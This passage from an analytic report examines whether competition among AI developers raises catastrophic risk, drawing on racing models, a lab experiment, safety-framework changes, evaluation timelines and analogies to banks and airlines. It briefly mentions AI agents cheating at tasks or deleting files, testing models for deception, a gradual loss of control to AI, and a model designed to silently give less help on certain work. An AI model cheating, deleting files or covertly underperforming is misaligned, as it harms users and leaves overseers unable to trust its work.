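The stag hunt depends on the assumption that joining a race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If each developer's AI could instead cause one independently, with the same probability p, the game is a stag hunt only when p is between 10 and 11 percent. Above 11 percent, a developer should hold back even if its rival builds. So it matters here too whether rivals' AIs would fail together or separately. Each developer's private estimate of p also matters, because a developer who puts p at 5 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 30 percent should hold back whatever its rival does.

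The example also lets firms choose only whether to build. The labs in Gan's model choose a speed, which is why their pledge fails even though a full-speed race carries a 75 percent risk.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race at speed 1 or pace themselves by following the threshold at speed g.

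A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, and two limits determine what happens:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is how much faster both firms' profits grow if both race than if both pace.
- (1 − g)α is how much faster one firm's profit grows if it races instead of pacing, whatever its rival does.

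With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, even after allowing for disaster, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.5 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm does best by doing what the other does. Both would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck in a race. If the hazard is above 1, the extra profit from speed doesn't cover the risk, even for a firm whose rival never slows down, so endless racing can't last.

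Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, because a firm gains less by getting ahead of a threshold that moves quickly. At g = 0.8 the limits are 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is the only outcome at a hazard of 0.45, where racing was the only outcome at g = 0.5.

In the middle range, the fear of setting off a race keeps each firm from speeding up. If one did, it could expect its rival to speed up too, and it would then earn only the profits of a joint race.

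### What rivals can and can't see

That fear restrains a firm only if its rival would notice in time. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before new models become visible, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing then fails however short the delay is if the hazard is below the lower limit, and survives any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit.

Between the limits, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the maximum delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms gain only a little from pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

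Quicker detection isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that safety doesn't improve with time, so the firms must decide how far to go before stopping. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they stop at a definite point, and this argument extends to more than two firms. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and racing forever makes disaster certain.

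But each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. With fast detection, a firm then loses little by continuing and waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can break an agreement to stop early, and only much better monitoring restores it.

Knowing how capable a rival is, rather than how fast it is moving, also has mixed effects. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of their study of international races, that developers compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. In their model, openness often makes the race safer overall. Armstrong and colleagues got the opposite result partly because they assumed that any lead, however small, wins the race.

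### Buying off the follower

A leader might persuade a follower to stop by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It models a deal like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, two countries are competing to reach transformative AI first. The leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the follower stops its own research. The leader is then sure to finish first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

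If ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they bring moderate benefits and the final prize is large, the leader and follower can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give an example in which only a gap of two discoveries allows a deal. If the follower is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it still has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather not share.

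Lower stakes can make a deal impossible. In that example, the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning. When Stafford and Trager made the two equal, the follower would have accepted a deal no matter how large the gap between it and the leader, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to offer one.

Paying the follower to stop can fail where sharing technology works. While the follower is idle, the gap between the firms grows until the leader no longer needs to pay, and a follower that foresees this will not stop. If the leader instead shares its older discoveries, the gap stays the same, so the follower can always threaten to start again. This deal can work even when the leader cannot detect secret research, provided such research is costly or accident-prone enough.

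The model has only two players, and a third would complicate the deal. A leader two discoveries ahead of one rival and five ahead of another might have reason to make a deal with the closer rival but not with the other, which would then keep racing.

Without a deal, a narrower gap between leader and follower can make a race safer or more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so catching up raises the danger. A capable follower that would hate to lose is willing to gamble on an unsafe version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

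### A smaller prize or fewer firms

In Gan's model, two changes that produce the same hurdle also produce the same risk, so we can directly compare removing a lab with shrinking the prize. Going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.0 percent. Halving the prize while keeping three labs lowers it only to about 5.8 percent. The prize would have to shrink by about 60 percent to reduce risk as much as removing a lab does. Gan tested a bigger cut, to a third of the original prize, which left a risk of 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for two labs.

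If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize would have to shrink by about 80 percent to have the same effect as removing one lab. Removing a lab also reduces the hazard externality, which accounts for more of the race when the risk is lower. With only one lab left, the hurdle falls to its level under the common rule, whereas abolishing the prize with three labs leaves the externality in place.

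Making the prize depend less on speed reduces the risk about as much as shrinking the prize. If a head start counted half as much, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a later model, the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent with the same three labs and the same prize.

In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information race, halving enmity does exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

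Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest reducing what a firm earns from getting ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a single firm with the same profit function would race whenever the hazard was below (1 − g)α, because no rival's progress would reduce its gains. With α = 2 and g = 0.5, that limit is 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 a monopolist would race, while two firms could hold each other to a safe pace. If α fell to 1.5, the limit would drop to 0.75, and at the same hazard racing would no longer be worthwhile for one firm or stable for two.

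In *Racing to Ruin*, the number of firms may not affect where they stop. If each advance raises a firm's profit by the same percentage regardless of its rival's capabilities, two firms that see each other's decisions immediately will stop at the same point as a monopolist.

The models give different results mainly because Gan's labs can't respond to each other, so each additional rival only adds pressure to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and retaliate, so a rival can also deter racing. Removing a competitor is therefore most useful when labs keep their best AI models hidden for a long time. If labs could reliably see each other's progress, a merger might do little to slow them down, and it could remove the one firm whose response the other feared.

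## Evidence on competition and safety

Racing models differ on whether an additional rival makes a developer speed up or slow down. There is only one frontier AI industry, so researchers cannot test these models by comparing industries that differ only in their number of firms. The available evidence comes from a laboratory experiment that simulated a race, from what AI companies have done as rivals caught up, and from older industries in which competition increased.

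### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level.

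A winner who had chosen Unsafe could still lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and the researchers varied nothing else. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't test whether more firms make a race more dangerous.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed the choices of 338. They had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who liked risk would play it more often. Neither prediction held. People played Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, in a version the researchers added later.

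The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. Even at the 90 percent maximum, that choice creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

The finding in the study's title comes from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. If both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out how each player began. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were higher for those who were ahead. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations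 of previous choices found no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the main analysis, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were more than 80 percent higher after the rival had done so. The increase was only 33 percent (p = 0.057) in another analysis that allowed each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

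The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so no player had to decide whether to endanger a bystander. That decision is the one that matters most in arguments about AI catastrophe.

### What companies promise if rivals are careless

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they look for and what safeguards they will use if they find them. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models.

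In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before weakening them, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

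Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped an earlier implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptably low. The policy argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player determines the risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation of careless rivals.

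Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivalry for changing its policy. It said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed that the models were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might not be able to build some of the planned safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

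A monopolist would have most of these problems too, because only the argument about falling behind requires a competitor. It would have the same trouble interpreting its tests and need the same protection against spies.

The change also did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered only its promises for the future, and that an escape clause in a footnote had already made the old promise conditional. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and concluded that being honest about this was better than retaining a promise it would not follow. But they worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

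The number of rivals affects how likely Anthropic's new policy is to require a delay. Anthropic still promises to delay a very powerful model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to delay until it matches its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those close to such a model can contain the risk. A single rival can cause either condition to fail. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the second condition, all of them would meet it 64 percent of the time with two rivals and 33 percent with five. The version Anthropic adopted in July 2026 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

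OpenAI's clause has the same weakness, since a single careless developer can trigger it. Williams and colleagues add that a company can't easily measure a rival's capabilities or see all of its safeguards, so it may lower its own safeguards by mistake. Several companies might also adjust at once, or each might accept a small increase in risk and treat the result as the new baseline. Ten successive increases of 5 percent, each arguably not meaningful, would raise the risk by 63 percent.

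### Testing time and costly restraint

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that they had six months to assess GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

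Public records since then show short tests but no steady decline. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, then spot-checked the results. They include:

| Model | Release | Time for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR, 6 days |
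| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR, three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research, under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI, 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI, 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

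GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the same market less than eight weeks apart. One company gave an evaluator three weeks to test its model, and the other gave two evaluators less than a week, so the number of competitors can't explain the difference. Many companies don't disclose how long evaluators had, and the table might look different if they did.

Most of these periods are too short for thorough work. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, may have lasted that long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined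 to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long.

Competition is a plausible cause of shorter testing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks as American companies hurried to release models. But they also complained about the cost of computing power and about sharing a slow connection to the model with other testers. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Ten releases with two weeks of testing each would get 20 weeks in total, not far short of GPT-4's six months. However, competition may be why companies release models so often.

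OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. The company was well ahead of its competitors at the time, which fits the idea that a leader with a long lead can be careful. But it also had much less experience testing models than it did later, and it had not yet built a large business on releasing them. Either of these could also explain the long testing period, and one company's history isn't enough to tell the explanations apart.

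Developers have sometimes accepted burdens for the sake of safety, even in a close race. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons, although it was unsure whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic later described the burden as reasonable, so this example shows a willingness to accept a moderate burden but doesn't show that a developer would accept a ruinous one.

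Developers gave up more by restricting releases in 2026, but the restrictions were not purely voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. A company loses less by complying if it expects the government to treat its rivals the same way. A developer can also have commercial reasons to withhold a model.

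### Banks with a licence to lose

Economists have studied for decades whether competition makes banks reckless. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that American banks had been cautious partly because their licences were valuable. Regulation had limited competition, and a bank that failed would lose its future profits. As governments relaxed those limits, the licences lost value and banks had less reason to be careful. He found that large bank holding companies with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on big uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

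Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz modeled the same idea in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year and its future profits are worth $90 million today. A gamble would add $3 million to this year's expected profit but carry a 10 percent chance of losing the licence. The bank refuses because the gamble would cost it an average of $9 million in future profits. If competition cuts its annual profit to $3 million, its future profits are worth only $27 million. The gamble then costs an average of $2.7 million in future profits, so the bank takes it.

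Like a bank that could lose its licence, an AI developer has something to lose if a disaster leads a government to shut it down. The profits it already expects to keep make it more careful, but the profits it would get only by finishing first, which are the prize in the racing models, make it less careful. Reducing the number of developers could increase both kinds of profit, so Keeley's finding doesn't show that a more concentrated AI industry would be safer.

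A bank's owners can't lose more than the bank is worth, and deposit insurance or taxpayers cover much of the rest. If an AI company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 1 percent of it. A valuable licence would therefore do much less to discourage a catastrophe than to discourage an ordinary accident that could put the company out of business.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued the reverse in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). In their model, borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with market power charges them more interest, so they take bigger risks to make a profit, and more of them default. Competition lowers interest rates and makes loans safer. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that lower rates also reduce the income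 a bank gets from borrowers who do repay, which it needs to cover its losses. In their model, the risk of bank failure generally falls as the first competitors enter the market, then rises once there are many.

The argument about borrowers has no obvious equivalent in AI, because paying more for a model doesn't give customers a reason to take more risks with it. But it does show that competition can either increase or reduce risk, depending on who chooses the risk.

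### Lenient inspectors and safer airlines

Vehicle emissions testing is closer to the AI case because the harm from lax testing falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed, which suggests that they passed more cars to keep customers.

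This is rare evidence about the effect of the number of firms itself, though areas with many garages may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Price rules also left garages with fewer legal ways to compete. AI companies can compete on price and quality, so they may face less pressure to please customers by being lenient. That pressure will be strongest where customers want something that endangers others, such as a model that refuses fewer requests.

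The comparison may fit AI evaluators even better than AI developers. Companies voluntarily let outside evaluators see their unreleased models, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". If a developer could choose among many evaluators, it could drop a strict one just as a driver can switch garages. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors became much more truthful when factories no longer chose and paid them and their work was randomly checked, and that the factories then polluted less.

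Airlines are the reassuring case, because accident rates continued their long decline after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978 and many new airlines entered the market. Critics had feared that the new airlines would save money on maintenance, and the pressure that worried them did exist. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller airlines.

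Airlines differ from AI developers in two important ways. Deregulation left the safety rules in place, so the Federal Aviation Administration still set minimum standards for every airline. A crash also kills the airline's own customers and crew and destroys its plane. Even so, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders only about 1 percent of their shares' value, much less than the accident cost society.

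### When customers pay for safety

Competition can improve safety if buyers want safety and can recognize it. A company with a good safety record may attract customers, business partners and talented employees more easily, as Williams and colleagues note, and may be better prepared for future regulation. Buyers can see some unsafe behavior themselves, such as an agent cheating at its work or deleting files, and that behavior makes the product worse. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, because each buyer would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

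Safety can even become a competitive weapon, as in Tsoy's model of firms that pay for their chatbots' mistakes. Suppose two travel agencies each earn $40 million, and it costs them 50 cents to supply something nobody would buy for more than a dollar. Safety training would reduce an agency's cost to 40 cents. Applying Tsoy's profit formula to two products that are partial substitutes gives these profits before the cost of training:

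| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trains its chatbot | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Only A does | $64.2 million | $34.8 million |
| Both do | $57.6 million | $57.6 million |

If the training costs $22 million, each agency gains by paying for it, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay and end up with $35.6 million, less than if neither had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the racing models, except that this one makes the product safer.

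The result depends on firms paying for their own accidents. If half the saving went to people outside the firm, the training would reduce the agency's cost only to 45 cents. If only one agency trained its chatbot, it would gain about $11 million, so it would not spend $22 million on the training. Nearly all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to outsiders, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the model.

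The company that supplies the underlying AI has weaker incentives to invest in safety than the agencies do. In the basic model, it pays nothing for accidents and benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge. It invests in safety before negotiating those fees, so its customers keep part of the value it creates. Tsoy's main analysis has just one supplier, so it can't show whether competition between frontier developers would make them safer.

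Anthropic has claimed that one careful developer can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safeguards. Anthropic judged in 2026 that this had partly succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy in 2023, and some companies later installed similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

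However, governments were also pushing companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and California, New York and the European Union have since made rules that call for them. Publishing a framework is also easier for a company than delaying a model. The evidence that companies copied each other's documents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any of them slowed down because a rival had.

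Companies may copy weaker promises as readily as stronger ones. Anthropic broadened its escape clause about competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April, though Google DeepMind removed its most explicit wording that September. Anthropic now promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcomed the promise to match rivals as support for a race to the top, but feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat from pausing as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

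## Monopoly pricing, profit and the choice to withhold AI

Most racing models simply assign a value to finishing first. For a company, much of that value is the profit it expects to earn afterward. That profit depends on how much competition the winner faces and whether it sells its AI at all.

### How a monopolist sets its price

Because extra output lowers the price of everything it already sells, a monopolist expands only until the net gain from one more unit just covers the marginal cost. At that point:

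(P − MC)/P = 1/elasticity

P is the price, MC is the marginal cost, and the elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 5, a fifth of the price is markup. Customers with no good alternative keep buying when the price rises, so their elasticity is low and they pay a large markup.

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply:

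| | Price | Units sold | Total profit | Customers' surplus | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Three Cournot rivals | 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

Customers' surplus is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay. Lost surplus is the value of sales that would have benefited both sides but don't happen. At the monopoly price of 60, the elasticity is 1.5, so the formula gives a markup of two-thirds of the price, or 40.

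Replacing the monopolist with three competing firms eliminates three-quarters of the lost surplus but only a quarter of the industry's profit. Each firm, however, earns only 400, compared with the monopolist's 1,600.

A monopolist that could charge each customer the most they would pay would sell all 80 units and earn 3,200. No surplus would be lost, but the customers would get none of it. A developer can partly achieve this by selling several versions of a model at different prices.

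### Slower diffusion

In the example, a monopoly halves the use of the product. It also passes on only half of any fall in costs. If the marginal cost drops from 20 to 10, the competitive price falls by 10 but the monopoly price by only 5.

A second firm with market power makes this worse. If the monopolist has to sell through a single distributor, it charges the distributor 60, the distributor charges customers 80, and sales fall to 20 units. If the two merged, the price would return to 60 and their combined profit would rise from 1,200 to 1,600. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related tradeoff when a model developer merges with a company that deploys its model. The deployer no longer pays a license fee, so it gains more from adapting the model to its needs, but it can't switch to a rival's model that might be easier to adapt.

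Slower diffusion is bad for customers, but it could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Companies and governments would hand over decisions to AI more slowly, which would delay the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But high prices would also limit the use of slightly weaker AI, and Christiano doubted that one project could take over because he expected such AI to be in use everywhere already.

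### The prize for winning

Suppose the winner of a race earns the monopoly profit of 1,600 a year for ten years, or 16,000 in total. If rivals instead match its model after four months and push the price down to cost, the winner earns only about 530. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months since January 2026.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who studies the economics of AI, thinks developers are racing for a windfall that doesn't exist (Graylin 2026, *The AGI Windfall Mirage*). He cites a stock-market filing in which SpaceX, the owner of xAI, put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it for "Enterprise Application". The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on IT and software, so he infers that the rest of the enterprise figure is the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. He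 expects most of that value to go to the companies that use AI, and eventually to their customers, because rival models will be cheap.

Even if the market is that large, its sellers won't necessarily make large profits. In the example, customers spend 1,600 under perfect competition and the sellers make no profit. Graylin is probably right that many forecasts confuse market size with profit. But his argument would slow the race only if the developers believed it, and a developer that wants a decisive strategic advantage isn't racing for sales revenue.

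Price competition could also make the remaining labs race harder. In Gan's model, their speed depends on the prize's share of what they have at stake, not on its size in dollars. If competition eliminates the profits every lab could have counted on and leaves only a few months of high prices for the leader, the prize is smaller but makes up everything the labs can earn. With three labs, that would raise the threshold for accepting a month's delay from 8.3 to about 15.8 percent. Price competition is therefore more likely to discourage firms from entering the race than to slow those that stay in it.

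### Paying for safety and for influence

The monopolist in the example could afford a safety program that costs 500 a year. The three Cournot rivals could pay for it only by sharing the cost, and under perfect competition nobody could pay for it.

A company that cares only about profit won't spend money on safety measures that don't pay for themselves, however rich it is. Profit helps safety if the company fears losing that profit, as banks with valuable licenses do, or if its managers care about safety and its owners let them spend the money.

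A monopolist can also spend its profit on keeping its monopoly. In the example, a law that keeps rivals out is worth 1,600 a year to the monopolist and costs customers 2,400. But if there are a thousand customers, each loses only 2.4 on average and has little reason to fight the law. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

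Large profits also attract political opposition. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in 2026 that if a few models captured all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Ben Thompson quotes the warning in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* and adds that Microsoft could be one of the losers. At least for now, governments can still restrict companies that have leading models. Thompson also describes the US government's June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply. It later restored access to Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

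### When keeping a model beats selling it

The monopoly-pricing argument assumes that the leader sells its AI, which many researchers doubt would happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. The sample wasn't random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

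The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't run the company's own experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries.

Both reasons act like a higher marginal cost. Suppose each unit sold in the earlier example uses computing power that would be worth 50 to the company's own research. The cost of selling a unit is then 50 instead of 20, so the best price rises from 60 to 75 and sales fall from 40 units to 25. At a cost of 100 or more, the best price is one that nobody will pay, so the company sells nothing, which amounts to withholding the AI.

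A company will often do some of both, because the first chips it gives to research are worth more than the last. It may also have uses for its AI besides research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that a company could give an internal model full access to its users' behavioral data, or use it to plan strategy, even if it considered those uses too sensitive or risky to offer to outsiders.

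The main reason to sell AI, mentioned in 10 interviews, was money. Research doesn't cover a lab's current expenses, and a startup founder pointed out that labs have to keep raising billions from investors who want to see revenue grow. A researcher at a frontier lab added that labs know much less than their customers about every field except AI, so they would gain more by trading with those customers than trying to replace them.

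Competition can give a developer a reason to withhold its AI or to sell it, depending on how close its rivals are. If rivals sell something just as good, the price falls toward cost, so the developer has a reason to withhold its AI and use its chips in its own lab, where they are worth more. But if the developer is ahead and expects rivals to catch up in four months, it has a reason to sell quickly, because it can charge a high price only until then.

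Developers can also avoid choosing between selling their best model and withholding it. They can sell a weaker model distilled from it, sell finished products while restricting direct access to the model, or sell to everyone but ban uses that would help competitors. Thompson expects Anthropic to do more of the second.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but declined to release it to the public. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company attributed this decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

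In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), Paulo Carvão called the invite-only release a departure from earlier releases of proprietary frontier models. It shows that a leading developer will sometimes keep its best model off the general market. Anyone who measured AI progress by public releases in March 2026 would have missed the strongest model.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos is poor evidence that developers hoard models to stay ahead. Anthropic sold access to selected organizations for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the launch partners, and all three develop their own AI models. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, but a company whose main aim was to keep the model from competitors would be unlikely to have started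 with those three. The programmer Simon Willison found the security reasons good enough in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

The restriction was also short. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. This timing fits the security explanation, since Anthropic began selling widely once it had the filters. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) gives the price as $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half that of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the relevant filters, was available only to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the two tiers still existed in September, when Anthropic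 updated both models.

Computing power was also scarce. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. If capacity was already short in April, restricting Mythos Preview would have lost Anthropic fewer sales, but that doesn't show that the shortage was the reason for the restriction.

The filters on Fable 5 are better evidence of how a leader might protect its lead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they also detect attempts at distillation and work on frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Originally, the model would have given less help with such work without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the limits visible after critics objected, and that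 it had expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A developer could have chosen these filters out of concern only for safety or only for its lead. The filters also remove much of the most common reason for withholding given in the interviews, because a developer that can reliably keep rivals from exploiting its model loses less by selling it.

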